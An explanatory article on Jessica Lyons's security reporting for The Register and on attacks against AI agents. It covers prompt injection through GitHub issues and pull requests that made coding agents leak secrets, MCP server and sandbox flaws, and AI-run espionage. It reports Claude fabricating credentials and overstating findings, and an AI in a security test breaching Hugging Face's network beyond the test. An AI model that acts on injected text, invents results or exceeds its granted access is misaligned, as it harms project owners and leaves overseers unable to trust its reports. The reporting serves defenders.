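# Jessica Lyons's reporting on AI agent security and AI-enabled threats for The Register

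## Who Jessica Lyons is and how she reports

Jessica Lyons, who earlier used the byline Jessica Lyons Hardcastle, has been cybersecurity editor of The Register, a British technology news website, since March 2022. She covers topics from government policy to practical advice for people who defend company networks. Her reporting on artificial intelligence covers attacks on the AI systems that companies now connect to their own files and accounts, as well as attackers who use AI.

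Mike Magee and John Lettice founded The Register in London in 1994 as an email newsletter called Chip Connection, and it became a daily online publication in 1998. Its masthead has a vulture and the motto "Biting the hand that feeds IT", a joke about living off the industry it covers. The editorial staff has only about 20 writers and production people, so one editor's habits have a large effect on how it covers any single subject.

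An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands or send messages. Krebs on Security (2026), a long-running security news site, described agents in March 2026 as programs with access to a user's computer, files and online services. Its example was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and had spread quickly since its release in November 2025.

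Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An email that a user asks an agent to summarise can therefore contain an attacker's instructions, and an agent, unlike a chatbot, can carry them out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says, "We simply don't know how to defend against these attacks." It recommends limiting the damage by running models inside controlled containers and splitting the work into small steps that a person can review.

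The other two terms concern software flaws. A CVE is a public identifier that lets users and security tools track a vulnerability. A bug bounty is a payment from a company to someone who reports a vulnerability to it. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, reasoning that flaws get fixed only if vendors receive and reward reports. But a company can pay a bounty privately without issuing a CVE, and much of a security reporter's work is covering such cases. One of them was the subject of The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

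### Career

Lyons had worked in journalism for more than two decades when The Register's publisher, Situation Publishing (2022), announced her appointment on 8 March 2022. She started at alternative weekly newspapers in California, where she covered state politics, crime and the environment. In 2009 she moved into business reporting as a freelance writer and editor, covering clean technology for publications including *Environment + Energy Leader*, the *Silicon Valley Business Journal* and *Solar Novus Today*. She joined the trade publication SDxCentral in 2017 as senior editor and later became managing editor. She covered cloud computing, networking and data centers there before focusing solely on security.

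In CyberWire's *LIVE FROM RSAC* (2026), a podcast interview published on 14 April 2026, Lyons said she "literally fell into" covering security. The staff at her previous publication were dividing up the beats and nobody wanted security, so as the newcomer, she got it. She took to it because the stories have built-in plots involving people trying to break in, people trying to keep them out, espionage and heists.

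The dates do not quite fit. Lyons put her time on the beat at "about a dozen years", which reaches back to roughly 2014. She also placed its start at the publication she worked for before The Register, and the appointment notice has her joining SDxCentral in 2017, nine years before the interview. She may have been rounding generously, or folding in earlier work; nothing on record settles it. (One member of the audience credited her with 12 years at The Register itself, which is simply a mistake, since she had just mentioned her fourth anniversary there.)

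Lyons had covered security for years before AI agents arrived, and she learned the subject as a reporter. The appointment notice lists no job in a security team or a laboratory. That is normal for security reporters, but it means she depends on technical people to tell her what an attack did and how much it matters, so her choice of those people is the most important part of her method.

Lyons was cybersecurity editor in the 2022 notice and still had that title in the 2026 interview and in *Black Hat and DEF CON are AI conferences now, too*, The Register's podcast notice from August 2026. An older listing for another podcast episode describes her as The Register's "security editor", which looks like a looser wording for the same job.

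### How she works

Most of what Lyons has explained about her method comes from the CyberWire interview. Christine Blake and Madison Farabaugh of W2 Communications recorded it before a live audience at a party during the RSA Conference, the security industry's big annual gathering in San Francisco. Blake remarked that many people in the room worked in public relations and marketing, so Lyons was describing her habits to people whose job is to get their clients into her stories. This made her specific about practical things, like whom she wants to meet and when to write to her, and probably also made her polite.

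She estimated that about 75% of her work is breaking news and daily stories and about 25% is longer, planned, analytical pieces, which she enjoys more. The planned pieces come out of the daily stories, when she notices that something keeps turning up and starts asking why. Sometimes the idea comes from a source instead, and she keeps in touch with certain good talkers because a conversation with them tends to give her several ideas at once. Interviews for a planned piece may stretch over a long time, because she sets it aside during heavy news weeks and finishes it when things are quiet.

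Those proportions are worth keeping in mind when reading her, or any reporter on a daily beat. A story written the same day usually has to rest on what the company, the researcher or the agency has just published, plus whoever picks up the phone. The feature is where there is time to compare five such announcements and notice that four of them describe the same weakness. By her estimate three quarters of the output is the first sort. (The figure was an off-the-cuff answer, and she said the balance shifts with the news.)

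An audience member asked Lyons how she keeps the subject fresh when the attacks are so often the same. She said she looks for detail. If a break-in began with a phishing email, she wants to know what the lure was, whom the attackers approached and how. She also wants readers to see the people affected. Her example was a theft of cancer patients' photographs, where readers would have learned almost nothing from a count of stolen gigabytes. Asking how an attack was done is also useful because the question is hard to answer with a slogan, and a source's inability to answer it is informative.

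Lyons likes to talk to chief information security officers, who are responsible for a company's defences, and to technical staff and threat intelligence people, who track attackers and write up what they find. She also likes sources with a military or FBI background. She told the room that she was "not interested in talking to your product manager". At this conference she had already interviewed Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, and gone to hear Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency.

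Lyons went back to a forecast that Joyce had given her the year before, which daily reporters often don't do. He had told her that AI would soon be able to write exploit code, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, and now he said that it could. Revisiting forecasts is a good habit, though in this case Joyce was confirming his own.

Lyons gets the most from one-on-one conversations, even those that don't lead to a story that week, because she learns what a person cares about and whom to call later. People lower their guard more face to face than on the phone, and more on the phone than in writing. A questioner complained to her that experts' written comments had begun to sound alike, presumably because everyone was putting the same question to the same chatbots. Lyons said she liked to think she could tell the difference, then added, "Maybe I'm not." She tries to get the person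 on a call, where it is easy to distinguish a conversational answer from one that has gone through legal and marketing. A call helps avoid both chatbot-written and company-vetted replies, but it doesn't help against a fluent speaker who has rehearsed.

### Vendors and hype

When Lyons joined The Register, she said in a notice from its publisher, Situation Publishing, that she could not wait to "cut through the marketing buzz". She described "plenty of hype around the next best buzzy acronym" and products that claim to solve every security problem at once. The notice was itself marketing. In it she also hoped to make The Register the "No. 1 cybersecurity news source" for its readers, and at the end Situation Publishing offers technology companies advertising, events and sales leads. The publisher therefore earns money from the kind of company whose marketing its security editor has promised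 to cut through. Most of the trade press is funded this way, and the arrangement is not evidence that an advertiser has ever influenced her stories, but it is a reason not to rely on her promise alone.

Four years later, the buzzy acronym had given way to an adjective, "agentic", the industry's word for anything to do with AI agents. Asked for her first impressions of the 2026 conference, Lyons said it was "all agentic AI all the time" and added, apparently with some irony, "Groundbreaking." She had not yet reached the exhibition floor and was going by her conversations, the program (she half-remembered a figure of 72 panels) and the windows along the street, which vendors had covered with slogans about agents running wild or being free to run. One person's impression from the opening of the event is better evidence about Lyons than about the industry, because it shows that she recognized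 the slogans as advertising and was already a little tired of them.

She does think there is substance behind the advertising, however. In the same conversation she said that the models had become much better and faster in the previous three to six months, and that she found it hard to picture the conference a year on. But she resists the idea that AI has made everything else obsolete. Attackers still use phishing, she said, "but now it'll have an AI angle to it", much as they followed their victims from office servers into the cloud. She was still surprised by how well voice phishing works, and she expects basic security hygiene, dull as it is, to be an issue forever. This is a fairly moderate position, in which much of the novelty is a new slant on old problems and the reporter's job is to identify what is actually new.

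The mood was darker by August, when Lyons spent a week in Las Vegas at Black Hat and DEF CON, the summer's two big hacker conferences. She again found that nearly every discussion was about AI. This time, according to The Register's podcast notice, people including current and former government leaders were worried about what AI might do to critical infrastructure. Their concern is a different kind of evidence from an advertising slogan. Still, a reporter who hears about one subject from everybody at two gatherings in a row has to work out how much of the agreement comes from events and how much from people listening to each other.

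Lyons's stated habits protect readers only partly from vendors' exaggeration. She refuses "on principle" to use certain jargon terms, which removes some of the selling, because a claim is easier to doubt in plain words. She also passes over the product manager, the person most directly paid to praise the product. But the security chief and the threat analyst often work for the same vendor. Lyons asked the publicists in the room to find out what kind of person she needs and then send her a list of those they have. This is sensible given her overfull week, but the vendor's publicist still draws up the list. The analyst on it may be candid and expert and still see only the attacks that his employer's products detect, and the employer will usually prefer to publish the alarming ones.

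Lyons still has good reasons to talk to vendors. Private companies hold what she called "a ton of great information" about what attackers are doing. Much of it exists nowhere else, so a security reporter who refused to speak to them would miss most of the news. Nobody at the event asked her about the precautions a reporter then has to take: asking to see the evidence, finding someone competent with no stake in the answer, and telling readers when a company declines to explain itself.

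Vendors also shape her calendar. Lyons said they save up their announcements for the conference, so the week before is slow and the week itself is so busy that anything not strikingly new can be overlooked. She starts planning in January. In the days before the event, she juggles interviews and embargoes (agreements to hold a story until a set hour) and decides which of the embargoed stories to cover at all. She told the publicists that the week or two afterwards is a better time for a proper conversation, because she can then focus on one subject, whereas any one announcement gets little attention during the conference.

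Lyons's choice of sources seems to have influenced one of her conclusions in the interview. Farabaugh asked about offensive cybersecurity, meaning a more aggressive American stance toward foreign spies in US networks. Lyons replied that everybody she had spoken to was "pretty on board with that" and that it would have a good deterrent effect. She may be right, but people who study deterrence in cyberspace disagree about it. She likes to hear from former soldiers and FBI agents, and the serving federal speakers had withdrawn from the conference, so she was always likely to find more agreement there than exists elsewhere. This was a quick answer on a stage, and she may well handle the question differently in print, with time to call someone who disagrees. This account relies on interviews and independent sources, not a reading of her archive, so it does not cover how she handles vendors' claims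 after interviewing them.

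## Attacks on AI agents shown by researchers

In August 2026 the bug bounty company YesWeHack recommended a Register story by Lyons in its newsletter, *One-upmanship on sandbox escapes, record-breaking Patch Tuesdays, the next evolution in pentesting* (2026). According to the story's headline, Google told a researcher "Nice catch!" and then denied a bounty for a flaw that it still hadn't fixed. It is unclear from the headline whether AI was involved, but similar disputes have arisen over AI agents. The best documented one began in April 2026 with a security engineer, Aonan Guan. The two fullest independent accounts, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and the article in The Next Web, do not mention Lyons. Independent coverage also doesn't establish which of The Register's stories on the Model Context Protocol, or on prompt injection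 from 2023 to 2025, she wrote.

### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code. On a public project, a stranger can usually open an issue, which reports a bug or requests a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a job when either arrives. These jobs used to be fixed scripts that ran tests or published a new version. Now many projects also hand the post to an AI agent, which answers the bug report or checks the proposed change for security holes. Microsoft threat researchers studied these setups in 2026 and noted that the temporary machine running the job may hold access tokens for the project, cloud credentials and keys to paid services.

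Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that a stranger's post could expose those secrets. The technique is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the model directly. Guan named his version "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that hackers use to direct machines they have taken over.

The attack worked on three products. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put his instructions in the title of a pull request, and the agent ran the commands and publicly posted a review containing the credentials it found. Google's Gemini CLI Action, an assistant for routine coding tasks, published its own key in a comment under an issue. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that the agent receives but the web page does not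 display. Copilot started only when a developer assigned the issue to it, whereas the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically as soon as the post appeared. Requiring a developer to assign the issue offers little protection, though, because someone who read it on the page first would have seen nothing odd.

All three agents read outside text and held secrets in the same session, and they could write where the attacker could see. Guan said the injected text "is context that the agent is designed to process", and so not a bug in the usual sense. Microsoft recommends that no automated job combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Removing any one of these would in principle stop the theft, but a code reviewer has to read strangers' code and post its review, so the usual fix is to remove the secrets. Even then, the agent needs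 a key to reach its own model, and Google's agent leaked that key.

Taking powerful tools away from the agent does not always help either. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, a May 2026 study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions (reusable components of these jobs), describes attacks in which the attacker's text influences the model's answer and a later script uses that answer, so the model does not need to run any commands itself.

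### How many projects are open to it

Guan and his collaborators then looked for the weakness at scale. In *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they collected 112,568 workflows, the files that define GitHub's automatic jobs, and found 4,174 that they could hijack. They tested the attacks in private copies of the projects with dummy secrets. The affected workflows relied on 15 widely used actions, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

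The result comes to about 3.7% of the collection, but that percentage is not very informative. The researchers took in recently active projects that had automatic jobs of any sort, and many of those jobs presumably involve no AI at all, so the share among jobs that do use an agent should be higher. On the other hand, dummy secrets cannot show what an attacker would have gained from the originals. Some of the 4,174 may guard a key that opens very little. The count is good evidence that the three products in Guan's April announcement were not oddities, and weaker evidence about how much damage was on offer. (The team also tested 9,154 public templates for n8n, a tool for automating business tasks, and could hijack only eight.)

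These attacks do not always succeed. *GitInject* (2026), published in June, reports that a direct request for credentials in the body of an issue failed against both a Claude-based and a Gemini-based tool. The newest models resisted such requests better in issues than in pull requests. The training that companies give their models therefore has some effect, but project owners can't rely on a defence that varies with where the request appears, and attackers can rephrase and try again. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

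Fendley and colleagues therefore put little faith in warnings to the model, because nothing makes it obey them. They would let only authorised users start the agent, or have a maintainer approve each outside post first. They would also give the agent only the credentials and tools its task requires, and restrict where it can send its output. Approval is probably the weakest of these measures, because a post can contain text that the maintainer cannot see, as in the Copilot case.

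### Bounties without advisories

Guan reported the Claude flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens and confirmed that it could. It then raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a $100 bounty in November. GitHub at first dismissed the Copilot finding as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid $500 in March 2026. The Next Web described Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reported it as $1,337, which would bring the total for the three attacks to $1,937.

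Guan's main complaint was that, at the time of his announcement, none of the companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have a flaw and what to do about it. Anthropic did add to the security section of its documentation. The lack of notice matters most to people on older versions. Many projects pin their tools, which means they stay on an exact version until someone changes it by hand, so that an update can't unexpectedly break anything. Without a CVE, vulnerability scanners don't flag the flaw, and the owner of a pinned project has no reason to update.

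Those owners had no advisory like the short one in GitLab's database for a later Claude Code flaw. It lists the affected versions, names 2.1.163 as the first safe one and advises people who update by hand to install the latest. Users on automatic updates already had the fix, so the notice is almost entirely for people who would not otherwise have known about the flaw.

The companies have a case, because a CVE normally describes a defect in certain versions that a later version fixes. GitHub told Guan that his work had "sparked some great internal discussions" but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. If the defect is the way models read text, every version has it and no update would resolve the CVE. The Next Web, which is critical of all three companies, accepts that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents.

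The fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective wording to the model's standing instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic had blocked its agent from using one tool, instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. Guan believed an adapted version of the attack on Claude would still work, but he had not attempted a full bypass after the change. The difficulty of writing a perfect notice is still a poor reason for not writing one, because both companies had made changes and people were still running the earlier versions.

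Guan and Anthropic soon disagreed again over Claude Code's network sandbox, which is supposed to block connections to any site the user has not approved. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan objected that Anthropic had fixed a hole in the sandbox without issuing a CVE or mentioning it in the release notes. He said the hole had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic replied that its own team had found the problem and shipped the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before his report arrived. Given those dates, Anthropic had good reason to treat his report as a duplicate. But users who had relied on the sandbox all winter would want to know about the flaw regardless of who found it first, and Anthropic's reply did not address that.

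Another researcher had earlier found that a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it. That flaw did get a CVE, but under the name of a software library inside Claude Code, so Claude Code users could miss it. Guan pointed out that most of them do not know the library exists.

Public records of such flaws became more common during 2026. Microsoft reported a separate weakness in Claude Code's GitHub Action on 29 April, Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, and Microsoft published an account that included the version number. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a June flaw in Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a malicious configuration file.

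At the Black Hat conference in August, researchers from the security company Novee presented attacks on the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had tested the agents in the companies' own GitHub projects with default settings, and a single malicious issue was enough to start an attack. Underhill (2026) reported in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that Anthropic issued several patches and eventually a CVE, the one in GitLab's database. Google changed which material its agent trusts when no person is present. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented that the file used in the attack is untrusted, though the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be exposed. None of these records covers the three flaws that Guan announced in April, which do not appear to have received a CVE.

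### What MCP adds

An agent on GitHub can reach one project and the machine that runs the job. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an agent reach much more. To let a model use a database, for example, someone runs a small program called an MCP server, which gives the model a list of actions and carries out the ones it selects. Every server follows the same standard, so connecting another takes little work, but each may bring in new text that an attacker could have written and new actions that the text could trigger.

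Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes to code, had three flaws. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker needed no access to the victim's computer, only some influence over what the assistant read, such as a web page or the description of an issue. The attacker could then delete files or load them into the model's context, and could run code on the machine if the user had also connected the MCP server for ordinary files. Cyata told The Register that "each MCP server might look safe in isolation," a remark that TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* repeats. Checking such a system is difficult because testing the servers one at a time would miss the worst outcome, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of servers.

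Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic fixed them that December. The flaws received three CVEs, according to The Next Web. This case may differ from Guan's because prompt injection here gave access to specific weaknesses in one program, which Anthropic could correct in a numbered version. But the sandbox hole was also a weakness of that kind and got no CVE, so this explains only part of the companies' behaviour.

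MCP also puts the GitHub agents themselves at risk. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), a June entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Claude Code's GitHub Action read its MCP settings from the code in a pull request. A stranger could therefore submit a pull request containing their own server settings and expose the project's secrets. The entry gives this a medium risk rating of 5.3.

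In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security criticises the design of the MCP standard, specifically how Anthropic's official MCP software handles operating system commands. OX says that every developer who builds on that software inherits the risk of an attacker running commands on the server. It raised the issue repeatedly from November 2025 and argued that one change to the protocol would have protected the products built on it. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), Anthropic declined to make the change and called the behaviour "expected".

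The disagreement is about whether Anthropic should take the precautions once or thousands of developers should take them separately. OX has the stronger practical argument, since some of those developers will certainly forget. Its numbers deserve more caution, because OX is a security vendor and its figure of 200,000 servers is an upper limit. It puts the number of publicly accessible servers at a little over 7,000. The download count also includes repeat downloads of the same package by the same developer.

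### From demonstration to use

A demonstration like Guan's proves that an attack works on a given version with given settings. It is close to the best possible evidence of that, especially when the company confirms the result, as all three did. It does not show how often criminals use the attack. The Next Web wrote of vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild", but it named no victim of the three GitHub flaws. TechRadar found no evidence that anyone had exploited the Git server flaws.

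Microsoft began its research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. In one project, an agent followed the injected instructions and added malicious code to a documentation page. The code would have attacked visitors' browsers if a maintainer had accepted the change. The project was a copy of a well-known one, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. According to AI News, Google researchers searched a huge public archive of web pages and found a growing number with hidden instructions for AI agents. AI News described such pages as "actively hijacking" companies' agents, which goes further than the finding, because the search did not measure how many agents followed the instructions.

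Attackers exploit far fewer flaws in ordinary software than they could. YesWeHack's newsletter cites an analysis by the security company VulnCheck of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help, of which attackers were confirmed to have exploited 14, or 1.3%. Attackers may exploit a larger share of the flaws in AI agents, because indirect prompt injection needs little more than a well-written paragraph in the right place. A theft that an agent carries out with its own legitimate access may also be hard to recognise afterwards, so a low count of known cases would be less reassuring than it is for ordinary software.

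The underlying weakness, prompt injection, remains. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026. Two months later, in Las Vegas, Novee's researchers presented new ways to compromise the agents that Anthropic and Google had patched in response to Guan.

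## Attackers' use of AI in company reports and expert testimony

In the CyberWire interview, Lyons gave the example of voice phishing, in which an attacker phones a company, often its help desk, and pretends to be an employee. The technique predates language models and works without them, but Lyons said AI can speed up research on the company before the call, so the caller sounds like someone who works there. During the call, it can sometimes supply a script on the fly, with answers to the help desk's questions.

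The attacker still has to persuade one person to let them in. A help desk that hangs up and calls the employee back on a number it already has should stop callers whether or not they use a chatbot. AI probably changes how many people can make a convincing call and how many companies each of them can try in a week.

Lyons joked that if companies had taken care of basic security hygiene, such as installing updates and closing old accounts, "we wouldn't have anything to write about." *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that experts also think familiar security measures, along with policy choices, can largely control the risks from language models. But such measures work only if companies apply them in time, and the most detailed evidence on AI-assisted attacks is largely about speed.

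### Anthropic's espionage report

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and in November published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

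The attackers had built a program that ran Claude Code for them. An operator entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It passed these to several copies of Claude, which used ordinary open-source hacking tools through MCP. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

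People intervened before Claude moved from scouting a system to attacking it, before it used stolen credentials to get further into the network, and before it took data out. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Extracting a database's contents took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

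From the pace and volume of requests, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure appears to leave out the building of the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had built it and called that the hardest part. Anthropic's shorter web summary, which has the same title as the full report, gave the figure as 80 to 90% of "the campaign", which is a bigger claim. The summary also gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second until Anthropic corrected it the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is much lower, though still too fast for a person.

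Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable, and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that other organisations need these indicators to find out whether the same intruders have been in their systems. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements.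 This helps those recipients defend themselves, but nobody else can check Anthropic's account.

Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does sell AI, and it recommended AI for defence in the same report. But the report also describes how spies fooled its product and how the product invented passwords, which would be odd details to include in an advertisement.

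Jen Easterly, the former head of the US cybersecurity agency whom Lyons interviewed the following spring, credited Anthropic for coming forward. She also asked how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. According to Anthropic's summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The question about acceleration is harder to answer. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but that compares Claude with people working by hand, and hackers have automated their scanning for decades.

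The attribution to China also rests largely on trust. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement, and the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that Anthropic had not explained how it reached its conclusion. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons: overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, a list of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there were others he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. That is possible, but they may just have wanted a good model and accepted the risk.

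Murray doubted that Claude Code worked much more reliably for the attackers than it does for everyone else, and thought its errors might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, gave a good reply to such criticism, arguing that a group trying to break into as many places as possible can tolerate a tool that spoils some attempts, because it can move on to other victims, while an agency after one well-guarded person cannot. He also thought that complaints about the off-the-shelf tools missed the point, since the innovation was the framework that ran them. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project on AI-assisted espionage than a regular intelligence operation.

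Uren's argument about the economics is persuasive. A few successes out of 30 is a poor result for a team that has spent weeks on each target, but quite a good one if each attempt takes about an hour of an operator's attention. The argument does not make the 80 to 90% figure easier to verify, and in November 2025 a reader could reasonably have believed the story while doubting that figure.

### Anthropic's findings in 2026

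Ten months later, Anthropic published much more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It wrote that GTG-1002's methods had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling. Operators still chose the targets and reviewed the output, but in most of the cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack.

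One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the software until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to detect a tool, because the attacker has to make another. Anthropic thinks attackers can now remove that advantage, "at least in theory".

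The group broke in using more familiar methods: phishing emails, fake software updates and tampered hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's general view on this point is close to Lyons's. It wrote that AI lets attackers carry out every stage of an ordinary operation faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, and that this is a greater risk than AI producing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on.

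Its cases involving ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it, fit this description. Most of the intrusions by suspected affiliates began with compromised credentials, though the affiliates also used voice phishing. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Another used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A third claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies they had also extorted.

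Good security practices would have prevented much of this, since leaving a key inside an app is a mistake no matter who finds it. But companies now have less time to correct their mistakes. In one case, an intruder started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later.

Anthropic also described criminals using prompt injection for profit. A Russian-speaking group put malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the vendor's keys to several companies' models. The attackers used the stolen keys to run their own operations at the vendor's expense and under its name. They tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days in an unsuccessful attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

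This evidence is better than that in the 2025 report. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups, which had been Beaumont's main demand, and it could point to a Microsoft report from July on the hotel Wi-Fi method. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and said they were not typical, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

Anthropic also sees only the attackers who use Claude and can report only those it catches, who may be the careless ones. The operator who searched the Android apps, for example, exposed the address of one of their own servers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* says that monitoring by AI companies will become "increasingly irrelevant" as people run powerful models on their own machines. Saade had said that a state group would be wiser to do that.

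### Rob Joyce's forecast

Outside experts can draw on more than what one company sees among its customers. In 2025, Rob Joyce told Lyons that AI would soon develop exploit code. Joyce spent more than 34 years at the National Security Agency and once led its elite hacking unit.

Whether Joyce was right depends a little on what counts as developing an exploit. If it means writing working code to attack a weakness in somebody's system, Claude was doing that for GTG-1002 by September 2025, about five months after Joyce spoke to Lyons. A harder test is developing an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Google (2026) told a congressional hearing in June that it had discovered a criminal who used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

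Anthropic's September report describes how a group can do this routinely. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, set agents to work on the built-in software of network and security appliances. The agents converted the software into a form they could analyse, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code on a copy of the product in a lab. They kept revising until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product in its own lab. Separately, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. Both cases support Joyce's forecast on the harder test too.

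Joyce has since made a more precise prediction in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026), his April response to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos. He said the model could produce a working exploit on the first try more than 80% of the time. He recalled his warning to The Register a year earlier and predicted that adversaries would have the same capabilities in perhaps six months, perhaps eighteen, and "certainly not longer". That means between October 2026 and October 2027, which is more useful than "soon" because the forecast can be proved wrong.

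Joyce's experience makes his judgement valuable, but he offers little data of his own. His essay discusses the model that Anthropic had just announced, so it should not count as independent confirmation of what the model can do. He also has a stake in the subject. Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce* lists a place on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and advisory positions with Microsoft, PwC and the security company BlueVoyant, among others. These positions don't count against a forecast that came true, but readers of an interview with him would want to know about them.

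By August he had a new example, the breach of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that he called it a "watershed moment" comparable to the Morris Worm, which disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. During an OpenAI security test, AI had gone beyond the test and entered parts of Hugging Face's network. No criminal had ordered the break-in, so it is evidence of what AI agents can do, but not much evidence of how attackers use them.

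AI agents were also the main subject for Lyons at Black Hat and DEF CON that month, and the officials she met there were worried about "recent events". The Register did not name those events in its podcast notice. Her report is good evidence of what experienced people feared that summer, but a company cannot judge from those fears how likely it is to face such an attack.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

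Defenders could also use AI to find flaws first. Joyce doubted this would be enough. "We suck at patching," he said at a Google conference in September 2025, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. He thought Google and other big technology companies might fix flaws as quickly as AI found them, but that much of the world's technology would not get the same attention. In his April essay he welcomed Project Glasswing, an effort to use Mythos to harden the products of companies such as Apple and Microsoft, but listed what it would leave out, including industrial controllers, city governments' systems and devices that will never receive another update.

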